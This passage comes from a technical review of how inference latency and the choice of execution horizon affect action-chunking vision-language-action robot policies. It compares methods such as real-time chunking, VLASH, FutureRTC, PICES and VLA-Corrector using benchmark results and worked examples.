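| Lazy asynchronous, s = 10 | 100% | 5 | 100–280 ms |
| Continuous asynchronous, s = 5 | 100% | 10 | 100–180 ms |

Reaction time is longer than observation age because an event can happen just after the camera takes an image. A robot that waits for each query must then finish the current query, execute the chunk and complete another query before it responds. This takes up to 400 milliseconds with s = 10. With continuous queries, the robot takes at most two query times to respond, or 200 milliseconds.

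In *VLASH*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2025) apply this calculation to π0.5 on an H100, a data-centre graphics card, where a query took 23.2 milliseconds. With 25 actions per chunk at 50 actions a second, the longest reaction time falls from 546 to 46 milliseconds, almost entirely because the robot no longer has to finish a half-second chunk. A robot that waited for a new query after every action (s = 1) would react within 66 milliseconds, but it would stand still more than half the time.

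### How long a query takes

Queries take longer on a computer that the robot carries. In *VLA-HWBench*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) timed 18 VLAs on two compact computers, Nvidia's Jetson AGX Thor and AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ PRO 395. They tested 19 configurations because one model can generate actions in two ways. Without optional speed-ups, a query took 77 milliseconds to 6.3 seconds on the Jetson and 114 milliseconds to 17.9 seconds on the AMD machine.

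The simulated robot in LIBERO executes one action every 50 milliseconds. Ten configurations on the Jetson and nine on the AMD machine generated actions at least that fast when the time for a query is divided by the number of actions in the chunk. Even the fastest query took longer than 50 milliseconds, so none of these configurations could have run closed loop at full speed.

Model size explained at most 15% of the variation in latency. The number of sequential passes through the network mattered far more. A flow-matching policy refines the whole chunk in a few passes, while a policy that writes its actions as text needs one pass for each token. VLA-0 writes 208 tokens per chunk, which takes 6.3 seconds on the Jetson. GR00T N1.7 was 53 times faster, with 3.1 billion parameters to VLA-0's 3.8 billion. In its published evaluation, VLA-0 executes only one of the eight actions it predicts per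 query. At that rate, 300 actions would take over half an hour of computing on the Jetson.

Xu and colleagues used software changes to cut a π0.5 query on the Jetson from 318 to 44 milliseconds. Compiling the network made it 2.5 times faster, running it with a specialised program gave another 1.8 times, and storing its weights in fewer bits gave another 1.6 times. The result is just fast enough for closed-loop rollouts at 20 actions a second. However, the fastest software supported only two of the 18 models, and compiling π0.5 changed its actions and could flip a gripper command.

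After these changes, memory speed limited the refinement passes on the Jetson, because each pass handles at most 41 tokens but reads all the weights of the action network. Predicting a few more actions per query should therefore add little time. This is a practical reason to predict long chunks even when the robot executes only part of them.

The next table gives the latency of π0.5 with 16-bit weights in the optimised software. Wen and colleagues report 99th-percentile latency for the three graphics cards, but the Jetson figure is a median.

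| Hardware | Time per query |
|---|---|
| Jetson AGX Thor | 73 ms |
| RTX 4090 | 33 ms |
| RTX 5090 | 27 ms |
| H100 | 18 ms |

A robot that uses a remote computer also has to send images and receive actions. In the real-robot tests in *FutureRTC* (Jiang, Zou and colleagues, 2026), neural network inference took 99 milliseconds, communication over the local connection took 40, and data processing and logging took 30. The total of about 170 milliseconds is five control steps at 30 actions a second, and a faster graphics card could shorten only the inference time.

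### Which tasks suffer from latency

Wen and colleagues tested when such delays matter on four LIBERO tasks that current VLAs solve almost perfectly when nothing moves. In each task, they moved one object along a closed path at a constant speed. The robot had to drop a package into a moving basket, set a bowl on a moving plate, pick up a bowl from a moving cabinet or open a drawer in a moving cabinet. It executed 20 actions per second, with s = 5 unless the schedule required otherwise, and made 200 attempts in each setting.

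When the objects were almost still, 200 milliseconds of latency changed π0.5's success rate by only a few percentage points when the policy waited for inference to finish. When the objects moved at 10 centimetres per second, 100 milliseconds of latency cut success at setting down the bowl from 71.5% to 40.5%, but success at picking it up fell less, from 86.5% to 74.0%.

Old images cause the most trouble in tasks that need precision. The bowl has to land within 3 centimetres of the plate's centre, and the plate moves 2 centimetres in 200 milliseconds. The basket allows more error because its opening is 12.2 centimetres wide. Tasks where the gripper has to keep up with a moving object suffer most from pauses. The policies learned from demonstrations with still objects, so they move at about the same speed however fast the target is. With 200 milliseconds of latency, pauses slowed the hand's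 approach to the basket by 34%, and the gripper couldn't keep pace with the drawer.

The researchers separated these two effects by treating latency as if it made the target move faster. The apparent speed is the real speed multiplied by

$$\lambda = 1+\alpha\,\frac{A-A_0}{A_0}+\beta\,\frac{I}{s}.$$

In this formula, A is the average observation age, $A_0$ is its value with s = 5 and no latency (two steps), and I is the number of idle steps per chunk. The coefficients α and β measure how sensitive a policy is to old images and to pauses in a given task. At 200 milliseconds with s = 5, A is six steps. The waiting robot has I = 4, and the lazy asynchronous robot has I = 0. Inserting the fitted coefficients for π0.5 gives these factors:

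| Task | Waiting for each chunk | Lazy asynchronous |
|---|---|---|
| Drop a package into a moving basket | 1.55 | 1.08 |
| Set a bowl on a moving plate | 1.92 | 1.66 |
| Pick up a bowl from a moving cabinet | 1.52 | 1.46 |
| Open a drawer in a moving cabinet | 2.07 | 0.94 |

For a robot that waits for inference to finish, the latency has the same effect as doubling the drawer's speed. Asynchronous execution removes that delay but helps little with picking up the bowl, where the main problem is acting on old images. The formula, when fitted to results at some latencies, predicted success rates at others with a typical error of 5.7 percentage points.

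Very frequent queries can more than make up for latency. With 50 milliseconds per query and continuous execution, the observation behind each action is one step old on average, half the age with s = 5 and no latency, and success at setting the bowl on a plate moving at 12.5 centimetres per second rose from 51.5% to 70.0%. At 200 milliseconds per query, neither asynchronous schedule consistently made up for the latency in setting down or picking up the bowl.

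Asynchronous execution can also lower success rates when almost nothing moves. With a 250-millisecond delay, the asynchronous robot skips the first five actions of each chunk and executes the next five, which are harder to predict. Its success rate at dropping the package into a nearly still basket fell from 93% to 76%, while the waiting robot succeeded in 91% of attempts.

These sensitivities depend on the policy as well as the task. With 200 milliseconds of latency and a basket moving at 10 centimetres per second, lazy execution raised π0.5's success rate from 48.5% to 81.5%, but GR00T N1.7's only from 30% to 32%. Pauses were the main problem for DynamicVLA, which was trained on moving objects, when it picked up a can, but they hardly affected π0.5 when it picked up the bowl. On a real arm running another VLA, MolmoAct2, every attempt with still objects succeeded at every latency. When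 a bowl moved at 5 centimetres per second, continuous execution succeeded in five of five attempts, lazy execution in four and waiting in two.

### The best horizon depends on the computer

The same policy can need different execution horizons on different machines. Wen and colleagues used their formula to choose schedules for four combinations of computer and network, then checked the choices by simulating the task of setting the bowl on a plate moving at 7.5 centimetres per second.

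| Computer and connection | Latency | Best schedule | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson on the robot | 73 ms | Continuous, s = 2 | 84.5% |
| RTX 4090 over Wi-Fi | 38 ms | Continuous, s = 1 | 95.0% |
| Shared H100 over 5G, at most 5 queries a second | 43 ms | Asynchronous, s = 4 | 82.0% |
| H100 in a distant data centre | 218 ms | Lazy, s = 5 | 41.5% |

The last two rows use the same graphics card, but the limit on queries forces a longer horizon in one, and the network delay more than halves success in the other. The setting s = 1 did best with the fastest connection, which fits Lazzati and colleagues' finding that π0.5 lost little on LIBERO when it replanned at every step.

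In Li and colleagues' study of what makes a VLA reactive, the best horizon on a real conveyor belt also depended on how long π0.5 had trained. It was s = 5 after 1,000 training steps, with 71.1% success, and s = 15 after 5,000, with 66.7%. The model trained for 5,000 steps barely moved at the start of each chunk, so with a short horizon it kept repeating that slow start, much like the robots that never finished unscrewing the bottle cap.

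Waiting greatly reduced success at short horizons. With s = 10, the waiting policies succeeded in 20% of attempts, compared with 60% to 75% for the asynchronous methods. A shorter horizon means more pauses, and the belt keeps moving during each one.

A method called FASTER delivers the first actions of a chunk early by giving them fewer refinement passes, but it did no better than real-time chunking (RTC) despite its lower latency. RTC joins chunks more smoothly. ABPolicy, which predicts smooth curves that continue the previous motion, performed best. When the robot carried out 30 actions a second instead of 20, success on the fast belt rose from 13% to 93% with ABPolicy and from 0% to 33% with FASTER. At the higher rate, the robot finishes the same chunk sooner, so the object moves less before the next image. With 15 attempts per setting, only large differences such as these are informative.

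Li and colleagues also varied the prediction horizon in two simulated benchmarks. Chunks of about one second worked best in both, or 25 actions in one and 30 in the other. Longer chunks did worse because the robot kept following a plan made before the object moved.

### Fewer refinement passes and longer chunks

Another way to shorten a query is to reduce N, the number of passes that turn random numbers into actions. The saving is limited because the vision-language model runs once per query however many passes there are. In *Coupling Execution Horizon and Sampling Depth in Flow-Matching VLA Policies*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured about 46 + 2.6N milliseconds per query for π0 on an A100 graphics card, which is 72 milliseconds with ten passes and 51 with two.

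Moving from s = 5 with ten passes to s = 20 with two reduces the computing time per executed action from 14.3 to 2.6 milliseconds. A factor of 4 in this saving comes from the longer horizon and only 1.4 from the fewer passes. The effect on success is more surprising. On LIBERO-10, two passes did worse than ten with the short horizon but better with the long one:

| π0 on LIBERO-10 | Ten passes | Two passes |
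|---|---|---|
| s = 5 | 81.2% | 78.5% |
| s = 20 | 86.9% | 90.5% |

The number of passes changes how much the sampled chunks differ from one another. Take a single action whose correct values have standard deviation σ, and let the initial random numbers have standard deviation 1. If both follow a bell curve, two passes reproduce the correct mean, but the spread is only

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{1+\sigma^2}.$$

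Yang and colleagues fitted σ = 0.587 to π0. With this σ, two passes give a spread of 0.26, or 44% of the correct value, and ten passes give 87%. In π0 itself, chunks from two passes spread about half as widely as chunks from ten.

If a robot executes 20 actions without a new observation, an unusual sample can carry it far off course, so a narrower spread of samples helps. With s = 5, a wider spread can help because each query gives a stuck robot another chance to try something different. In a test of this explanation, reusing the same random numbers at every query cut success at s = 5 from 81.2% to 42.3% with ten passes, but only from 78.5% to 72.9% with two.

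However, the spread does not fully explain the pattern, because rescaling the initial random numbers to match the final spread did not reproduce it and lowered success in most settings. The pattern was also weaker on 50 simulated two-armed tasks, where π0.5 lost 6.9 percentage points with two passes at s = 10 and gained 1.6 at s = 50. For π0, the effect of using fewer passes did not clearly depend on the horizon.

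In four real-arm tasks with stationary objects, two sampling passes did better than the usual number when the robot executed full chunks, by 6.9 to 11.3 points depending on the model. In a fifth task, the robot had to take a tomato from a turntable moving at about 8 centimetres per second. Full chunks failed badly there with either number of passes, so using fewer passes could not make up for the lack of a recent image.

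A single pass saves more time but carries more risk. In Yang and colleagues' tests, it cut π0's success at s = 2 from 74.8% to 48.7%. In *Same Path, Less Time*, Chen (2026) replaced the random starting values with zeros, so that one pass approximates the average chunk. For SmolVLA, a small open VLA, this reduced latency from five control steps to one. It also raised success from 53% to 80.5% in asynchronous execution that ran faster than the demonstrations. Differences in models, horizons and starting values may explain why one pass worked much better in Chen's tests.

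### Why a new chunk starts from a stale state

In each new chunk, the robot must skip the actions for steps that have already passed. If it starts from the first action instead, it repeats motion it has already made. With SmolVLA on LIBERO and a delay of five steps, Jiang and colleagues measured 26.1% success when the robot started from the first action and 70.3% when it skipped the outdated ones.

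Skipping the new chunk's opening actions can still cause errors, because the policy planned the later actions as if the robot would execute the opening ones. Suppose an image shows the gripper in front of an obstacle. While the policy computes a new chunk from that image, the old chunk moves the gripper 10 mm to the left. The new chunk passes the obstacle on the right and would have the gripper 10 mm to the right by its sixth action. With absolute targets, switching to that action makes the gripper jump 20 mm in one step. With displacements, the gripper does not jump, but it follows the rest of the right-hand route from a position on the left and may hit the obstacle.

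### Freezing the actions already committed

RTC, introduced in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025), prevents this mismatch. The robot will certainly execute the next d actions of the old chunk, so RTC fixes those actions in the new chunk and has the policy generate the rest to match, like filling in the missing part of a picture.

Take H = 50, s = 25 and d = 6. When the query starts, 25 actions of the old chunk remain, and each action in the new chunk gets a weight:

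- The first six have weight 1, because the robot will execute the old actions in their place.
- The next 19 overlap with old actions that the robot can still change. Their weight falls from 0.88 for the seventh action to 0.19 for the sixteenth and almost 0 for the twenty-fifth.
- The last 25 have weight 0 and are entirely new.

In each refinement pass, RTC estimates the finished chunk and compares it with the old actions. It multiplies the differences by the weights, then backpropagates through the network to find how to change the unfinished chunk to reduce these weighted differences. The gradual weights matter because fixing only a few actions at the start may not keep the policy on the same route. RTC needs no retraining, but the execution horizon must lie between d and H − d so that the robot never runs out of actions.

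Black and colleagues tested RTC with π0.5 on six real two-armed tasks, including lighting a candle and plugging in a network cable, over 480 episodes with up to 200 milliseconds of added latency. The added latency did not reduce how much of the tasks RTC completed per minute, while the robot that paused for inference slowed steadily. RTC finished tasks sooner even after the researchers subtracted the pauses, which suggests that it also made fewer mistakes. With the added latency, temporal ensembling shook the arms so much that it triggered the robot's safety stop.

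This method makes the robot slower to adapt. A new image can't change the frozen actions, and the weights keep the following ones close to the old plan, even if an object has moved. The backward calculation also raised latency from 76 to 97 milliseconds in these tests, and from 23.2 to 48.4 milliseconds on an H100 in measurements by Tang and colleagues. Each observation is therefore older by the time the robot acts on it. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) avoids this added latency by adapting the policy to delays during training.

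### Predicting where the next chunk will begin

Tang and colleagues' VLASH instead estimates where the arm will be when the new chunk is ready. The actions the robot will execute in the meantime are already set when the query starts. If they are displacements, VLASH adds them to the current position, and if they are absolute targets, it uses the last one. The policy plans from this estimated position and the current image, so the robot can execute the new chunk from its first action.

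Existing VLAs tend to rely on images and make little use of the arm's position, so they need further training to predict actions from an image and a later arm position. Each training example pairs an image with the arm's position a few steps later and the actions that follow from that moment. The same image appears with several positions, each with its own correct action chunk, so the network has to use the position to predict the right chunk.

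VLASH adds no computing time while the robot runs. In 12 fast simulated tasks with a delay of four steps, it succeeded in 81.7% of attempts, compared with 51.2% for asynchronous execution that did not correct the mismatch. On a real robot with π0.5, it returned 11 of 20 table-tennis serves, while RTC, plain asynchronous execution and waiting returned none. In a whack-a-mole game, it scored 28.8 hits per round, compared with 11.0 for RTC and 3.2 for waiting. RTC's longer latency probably accounts for part of the gap between it and VLASH.

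VLASH still uses an old image, though. It predicts the arm's future position but not the ball's, so it depends on short queries when objects move. It also assumes that the arm carries out its commands. If tracking lag leaves a gripper 15 mm behind its target, as in the example from the section on controller error, a prediction based on targets starts the next chunk 15 mm too far ahead.

FutureRTC addresses both gaps for the robot's own motion. A small network corrects the predicted arm position, using the difference between commanded and actual motion in the demonstrations. A second network predicts what the camera will show by shifting the VLA's image features that belong to the moving arm and filling in the areas that the arm uncovers. The VLA needs no retraining, and the additions take about 3 milliseconds per query.

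Jiang and colleagues compared the methods on LIBERO with π0.5 and s = 25, at delays from 0.25 to 1 second.

| Method | 5 steps | 10 steps | 15 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skipping outdated actions only | 89.5% | 82.7% | 76.3% | 68.3% |
| RTC | 89.9% | 83.2% | 77.5% | 73.7% |
| VLASH | 88.0% | 83.4% | 79.5% | 74.5% |
| FutureRTC | 94.2% | 92.4% | 91.0% | 88.5% |

FutureRTC helped at both short and long delays, while RTC and VLASH helped only at long ones. FutureRTC also did best on three real-world tasks with two arms: stacking plates, folding a towel and hanging cups on a rack.

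FutureRTC predicts the new view from the robot's planned actions, so it suits all of these tasks, where objects move mainly when the robot moves them. If someone pushes a plate aside or a peg slips in the gripper during the query, the predicted view still shows the object where it would have been otherwise. The policy then plans from a view that lacks the change it needs to correct for, and the robot can respond only after a later image shows the change and another query is complete.

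## Policies that decide during execution when to replan

All the schedules so far fix the execution horizon s before the episode starts. But a robot carrying a peg through empty space can act on an old image for longer than one lowering the peg into a hole. With a *variable execution horizon*, the robot chooses s separately for each chunk or cuts a chunk short.

Most methods choose s when they query the policy, based on its output. They can shorten chunks where execution is likely to go wrong, but they can't respond to a slip that happens after the query. To respond to one, the robot has to keep checking camera images while it executes the chunk.

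Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Knows Its Limits*, give a simple model of why one horizon may not suit a whole task. Suppose each switch between chunks costs δ, and drift within a chunk of s actions costs ks ln s, where k is larger when the next moments are harder to predict. The cost per step is then

$$\frac{\delta}{s}+k\ln s,$$

which is lowest at s = δ/k. Take δ = 1, with k = 1/16 in free motion and k = 1/4 near contact. The best horizons are 16 and 4. If the robot spends half its steps in each phase, the best single horizon is 6.4. Switching between 16 and 4 lowers the total cost by about 7%, but it takes exactly as many queries as the single horizon. In this model, a variable horizon moves queries to where they are worth most and doesn't reduce their number. The formula for drift is only an assumption, so the 7% is an illustration.

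### Disagreement among sampled chunks

A diffusion or flow-matching policy produces a different chunk for each set of random numbers. If several chunks from one image stay close together for ten actions and then spread apart, ten is a natural horizon. Wang and colleagues tested such a rule:

1. Sample four chunks from the current observation.
2. Compute the variance of the four predictions for each future step.
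3. Average the chunks and execute the result up to the first step at which the variance exceeds a threshold.

*Accelerating VLA Inference with Perturbation Informed Execution* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method, AAC, which chooses the horizon from the entropy of the sampled actions. For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the entropy is ½ ln(2πeσ²), so it increases with the variance.

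With π0.5 and H = 50 on LIBERO-10, the variance rule succeeded in 79.2% of attempts at the best of four thresholds, while the best fixed horizon succeeded in 91.9%. Averaging may partly explain the gap, because the average of two routes can be a path that follows neither of them.

### Attention weights

Wang and colleagues propose AutoHorizon, which needs only one sample. The action network of π0.5 computes all the actions of a chunk together, and its *attention weights* determine how much each action draws on each of the others. These weights are high near the first and last actions and fall off sharply in between. AutoHorizon treats the point where they level off as the limit of reliable prediction:

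1. Average the weights over the network's layers and scale them so that each action's weights add up to 1.
2. For each action, compute μ, the average position in the chunk that it draws on. If μ would fall from one action to the next, keep the previous value.
3. Ignore the tenth of the actions whose weights are spread most evenly. Among the rest, find the first at which μ grows by less than 0.3.
4. Round μ down at that action and add 1 to get the horizon.
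5. Repeat the procedure from the end of the chunk backwards. If the two stretches together cover the chunk, execute all of it.

If μ is 9.0, 10.1, 10.9 and 11.0 for the first four actions, it grows by only 0.1 at the fourth, and the robot executes 12 actions.

On four LIBERO task sets with H = 50, AutoHorizon beat the best fixed horizon by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points. Wang and colleagues also tested the two whole-number horizons on either side of AutoHorizon's average horizon, and AutoHorizon beat the better of the two by 0.2 to 0.8 points. With 750 episodes per task set, chance could explain these differences. AutoHorizon is still useful because it finds a near-best horizon without a search, and a bad choice of horizon can lower success substantially. For example, executing all 50 actions cut success on LIBERO-10 to 68.6%.

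*PACE* (2026) applies a fixed rule to the predicted chunk alone, so it needs neither extra samples nor access to the network's internals.

### Checking a draft before executing it

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Execution Commitment of Vision-Language-Action Models*, treat the chunk as a draft and execute only the part that survives a second prediction. Their method, A³, has five steps:

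1. Sample eight chunks and add up the displacements in each to get eight paths.
2. Group similar paths, choose a group that is both large and compact, and take its most central chunk as the draft.
3. Score each action in the draft by how closely the group's paths agree at that step.
4. Predict each action again in two ways, once with all higher-scoring actions held fixed and once with all earlier actions held fixed.
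5. Stop before the first action that changes by more than a set tolerance in either test.

Comparing paths instead of single actions reveals differences that accumulate over steps. Two chunks that differ by 0.2 mm per step in the same direction end 3.2 mm apart after 16 steps. Grouping similar paths also avoids averaging a route on the left with one on the right.

The tolerance is generous, at one standard deviation of the actions in the training data. On LIBERO with H = 10, A³ executed 9.7 actions on average and succeeded in about 98.1% of attempts, compared with 97.6% for executing all ten. A³ helped more on four real tasks with H = 20, where it executed 13.5 actions on average. Most of the gain came from hanging a mug on a hook, which succeeded in 12 of 20 attempts, compared with 7 for the best fixed horizon.

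### Disturbing the policy's random numbers

Lee and colleagues measure how much a chunk changes when its random starting numbers change slightly. Their method, PICES, works as follows:

1. Draw three sets of random numbers and make a slightly altered copy of each.
2. Generate all six chunks in one query.
3. For each original chunk and its altered copy, compute the sensitivity of every action,

$$G_k=\frac{\|\tilde a_k-a_k\|^2}{\|\Delta z\|^2},$$

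where $a_k$ and $\tilde a_k$ are the original and altered actions at position k, and Δz is the change in the random numbers.

4. Let S be the average sensitivity over the first W actions. Discard original chunks whose S is above the median.
5. For each remaining chunk, set the horizon at the first point after W where the sensitivity exceeds S, or at H if it never does. Execute the chunk with the longest horizon.

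When a real arm stacked one cube on another, PICES chose horizons of 12 actions for the approach, 16 for carrying the cube, and 8 near the grasp and the placement. It could not go below 8, because W is also the minimum horizon and the researchers had set it to 8, the best fixed horizon in their tests. In these tests, PICES therefore only lengthened chunks relative to that fixed horizon, which the researchers still had to find first.

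### Comparing expected and observed images

VLA-Corrector, by Pan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Corrector*, can interrupt a chunk that is already under way. A separate network with about 40 million parameters learns from demonstrations how an action should change the image features that the VLA computes. During execution, the monitor repeats this procedure at every step:

1. Compare the expected change in the features with the observed change, using the mismatch score

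$$E=1-\cos(\text{expected change},\ \text{observed change}).$$

2. Take the median of the last 15 scores and their median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance of a score from that median.
3. Count the score as abnormal if it exceeds the median by more than three times that deviation.
4. After five abnormal scores in a row, discard the rest of the chunk and query the policy again.

Requiring five abnormal scores prevents a single bad image from stopping the robot. But the monitor can miss a slow drift because its threshold depends on recent scores. If the score rises by r at every step, the newest score is 7r above the median of the last 15. The median absolute deviation is 4r, so the threshold is 12r above the median and the monitor never fires.

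A sudden slip is easier to detect. In the peg example from the first section, the robot takes ten steps a second and H = 16. It begins its third chunk at step 33, and the peg slips after step 35. Suppose the monitor compares images ten steps apart, normal scores are around 0.10 with a median absolute deviation of 0.02, and the slip raises the score to 0.40. The threshold is about 0.16. The image before each step from 36 to 40 scores above it, so the monitor fires before step 40. The robot drops the last nine moves of the chunk and starts a new one.

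| Schedule | First query after the slip | Old moves executed after the slip | Queries in 64 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 8 | before step 41 | 5 | 8 |
| s = 16 | before step 49 | 13 | 4 |
| s = 16 with the monitor | before step 40 | 4 | 5 |

The monitored robot responds one step sooner than the robot with s = 8 and makes three fewer queries. If nothing slipped, it would save four queries, and each false alarm would reduce that saving by at most one. A method that picks s = 16 before step 33 does no better than the second row, because the image at that moment shows no sign of the coming slip.

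### Comparing the old plan with a new one

*Improving Generative Behavior Cloning via Self-Guidance and Adaptive Chunking* (Lee et al., 2025) compares the rest of the old chunk with a newly predicted one. The two are similar while the arm carries an object and differ more when it attempts a grasp. The robot keeps the old chunk while the predictions are similar, which avoids jitter, and switches to the new one when they diverge.

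Every such comparison requires a new prediction, so this method doesn't reduce queries as the others do. Its reported computation is a sixteenth of Bidirectional Decoding's, which is consistent with evaluating the network twice per step instead of drawing 32 chunks.

The second evaluation is for *self-guidance*, which makes each new chunk respond more strongly to recent changes. In every refinement pass, a diffusion policy estimates the noise ε that it should remove from the unfinished chunk. Self-guidance combines the estimate based on the current observation $o_t$ with one based on an older observation $o_{t-m}$:

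$$\epsilon_{\text{new}}=(1+w)\,\epsilon(o_t)-w\,\epsilon(o_{t-m}).$$

If these outputs were simple moves of 4 mm from the older observation and 5 mm from the current one, w = 0.5 would give 5.5 mm. The result extends the change between the two outputs, as if the policy had seen an observation from slightly in the future. In tests by So and colleagues, the best w rose with the amount of random disturbance, and self-guidance also helped without added disturbance.

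Together, the two techniques outperformed a standard diffusion policy by 23% and Bidirectional Decoding by 12%. But Lazzati and colleagues found a benefit from old observations with delayed policies. Self-guidance works against that benefit, so it may hurt performance around a demonstrator's pauses.

### Learning the horizon from task success

*Dynamic Execution Horizon Prediction for Chunk-based Robot Policies* (Zhao, Bogdanovic and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to choose the execution horizon. The method, DEHP, leaves the cloned policy unchanged and adds a small network that takes the current observation and the predicted chunk and outputs a probability for each horizon from 1 to H. The robot receives a reward only if it completes the task.

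After each chunk, training compares the outcome with what the robot could expect at the start:

$$R+\gamma^{s}V(x_{t+s})-V(x_t).$$

Here R is the reward during the chunk, V(x) is the expected future reward from state x, γ is the discount per step, and the exponent s is the number of control steps. Because discounting depends on control steps, splitting the same motion into more or fewer chunks does not by itself change the total reward. In the simplest case, a positive result makes the chosen horizon more likely in similar situations.

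In one simulated task, an arm inserted three pegs into holes with clearances of 2, 4 and 6 mm. Without added noise, DEHP raised the success rate from 71.5% with a fixed horizon of s = 6 to 93.2%. It often chose a horizon near 1 during the tightest insertion and longer ones in free motion. With strong noise in the executed actions, the success rate was 37.7% for the baseline and 61.4% for DEHP. This comparison overstates DEHP's advantage because the baseline still used s = 6, even though s = 2 worked better at that noise level.

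In a task where the arm had to fit and screw in a table leg, DEHP reached 95.2%, while the best fixed horizon, s = 24, reached 70.3%. Giving the policies exact object positions instead of camera images may have helped. It may also have helped that the program that supplied the demonstrations added noise to its actions. The data therefore contained corrections, and a policy that has learned to correct errors gains more from a well-timed query.

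### Savings against the best fixed horizon

A variable horizon can look good merely because it was compared with a poor default, so the next table compares each method with the most successful fixed horizon its developers tested. MetaWorld, RoboTwin and SimplerEnv are sets of simulated manipulation tasks.

| Method and tasks | Variable horizon | Best fixed horizon tested |
|---|---|---|
| PICES, three real tasks | 93.5%, 118.7 queries | 90.7%, 174.9 queries (s = 8) |
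| PICES, SimplerEnv | 68.7%, 18.6 queries | 68.5%, 46.8 queries (s = 1) |
| A³, four real tasks | 84.6%, 17.2 queries | 79.2%, 17.7 queries (s = 15) |
| VLA-Corrector, MetaWorld, at most 20 actions per chunk | 69.1%, 10.0 queries | 64.5%, 20.4 queries (s = 10) |
| VLA-Corrector, RoboTwin, at most 50 actions per chunk | 73.1%, 6.9 queries | 69.4%, 9.4 queries (s = 30) |
| AutoHorizon, LIBERO-10 | 92.1%, queries not reported | 91.9% (s = 15) |
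| DEHP, table leg | 95.2%, queries not reported | 70.3% (s = 24) |

On the real arm, PICES matched the best fixed horizon with 32% fewer queries. The difference in success, about three attempts in 108, could be chance. On SimplerEnv, s = 2 did almost as well as s = 1 with 26.6 queries, so the practical saving there is about 30%. Each PICES query generates six chunks, which raised the time per query from 127 to 137 milliseconds on a Jetson Thor computer in the real-arm comparison.

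On MetaWorld, VLA-Corrector halved the number of queries and succeeded more often. However, the shortest fixed horizon in that comparison was ten actions, and success was still rising as horizons got shorter. On RoboTwin, Pan and colleagues tested only two fixed horizons. Every interruption brings the next query forward, but a robot that succeeds sooner also makes fewer queries because the episode ends. With chunks of up to 50 actions on MetaWorld, VLA-Corrector made 4.98 queries per episode, slightly fewer than the 5.15 made with uninterrupted chunks. Its success rate was 58.7%, compared with 48.7% for uninterrupted chunks and 64.5% for a fixed horizon of ten actions (s = 10).

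Lee and colleagues also ran three of the competing methods on SimplerEnv, where short fixed horizons work best.

| Method | Success | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| s = 8 | 45.3% | 8.6 |
| AAC | 47.3% | 10.1 |
| AutoHorizon | 50.3% | 12.3 |
| s = 6 | 51.2% | 14.3 |
| PICES | 68.7% | 18.6 |
| A³ | 58.3% | 18.8 |
| s = 4 | 60.8% | 19.4 |

AAC, AutoHorizon and A³ all came within about 1.5 points of what a fixed horizon with the same number of queries would achieve, as estimated by linear interpolation between neighbouring fixed horizons. They also chose chunks that were far too long for these tasks, since s = 2 reached 68.3%. Lee and colleagues tested these rivals to their own method using each one's published code, so careful tuning might improve the results. Even so, varying the horizon is evidently not enough unless it varies at the right moments.

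### Confidence is not a measure of safety

Disagreement, attention, repeated prediction and sensitivity to random numbers all describe the policy's output, but whether the robot can safely continue depends on how the arm and the objects will respond to an error. Goyal measured this response by shifting the gripper in simulation.

A policy can be confident about a wrong action. If a cube sits crooked in the gripper, as in the earlier example, all eight samples may agree on lifting it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that A³ can't detect a wrong prediction that stays the same across samples and repeated predictions. They suggest adding a separately trained model of how the scene will change.

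A policy can also be uncertain when there is no danger. When the robot can pass an obstacle on either side, its sampled paths differ even though both routes are safe. A rule based on variance then shortens the chunk, which gives the robot more chances to change sides. A³ avoids this mistake by grouping the paths.

PICES perturbs the policy's random numbers rather than the robot. A chunk that hardly changes under this test may still fail if the gripper is 2 mm out of place. Lee and colleagues note that their sensitivity measure does not bound an action's error, and they rely on experiments to justify it.

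The spread of samples also depends on settings unrelated to the task. In tests by Yang and colleagues, cutting π0's refinement passes from ten to two roughly halved the spread. With the same variance threshold, a robot would then run longer chunks, even though the arm and objects were the same.

The developers mainly defend their methods by arguing that they choose sensible horizons in practice, long in free motion and short near grasps and placements. This pattern suits insertion but not every kind of contact. A method that shortens every chunk near contact would risk causing the same loop that kept the robots in *REACT* from unscrewing a bottle cap.

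This objection applies less to VLA-Corrector and DEHP, because VLA-Corrector observes what actually happened and DEHP learns from success and failure. But both need suitable data. When Pan and colleagues trained VLA-Corrector's monitoring network on MetaWorld demonstrations, it raised success on MetaWorld by 10 points, but when they trained it on LIBERO, the gain was only 3. DEHP needs many trial runs with a clear measure of success.

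### Late triggers and missing recoveries

A monitor responds only after something has gone wrong. VLA-Corrector requires five abnormal scores, which span 0.4 seconds at ten steps a second, and the next query took another 0.24 seconds on an A100 graphics card. If the peg touches the rim 0.3 seconds after it slips, the trigger can't prevent the contact. Requiring only two abnormal scores would cut the first delay to 0.1 seconds but cause more false alarms.

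In tests on a real arm where a person moved the object or its target during the task, the response was often fast enough, and success rose from 40.0% to 68.3% over 60 attempts with each method. Pan and colleagues report that some of the remaining failures occurred when the disturbance came after the gripper had reached an awkward position. Chen and colleagues describe a similar limit in the mug task, where errors of less than a centimetre were harmless earlier in the motion but could not be corrected once the handle met the hook.

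Even a timely query helps only if the policy can recover, as Pan and colleagues point out. Their VLA-Corrector both requests a new chunk and changes it. After an interruption, it subtracts the observed change in the image features from the expected change. If the peg should have moved 4 mm towards the hole but moved only 1 mm, the difference corresponds to the missing 3 mm. During refinement, gradients steer the new chunk so that the predicted effect of its first action points in the direction of this difference. This adds about 11 milliseconds to the query.

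An experiment with 2,500 simulated episodes per method separated the effect of the timing from the effect of the steering. All four versions computed new chunks while the arm was moving and made about four queries per 100 steps.

| When the policy replans | How it replans | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Every 26 steps | normally | 61.3% |
| When the monitor fires, and otherwise at the end of the chunk | normally | 62.4% |
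| When the monitor fires, and otherwise at the end of the chunk | steered in a random direction after an interruption | 61.9% |
| When the monitor fires, and otherwise at the end of the chunk | steered towards the missing change after an interruption | 67.1% |

Choosing when to query added only about one point over evenly spaced queries, which could be due to chance. Steering the new chunk added almost five points, so most of the benefit in this experiment came from better correction rather than better timing. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that steering can't produce a recovery the policy can't represent.

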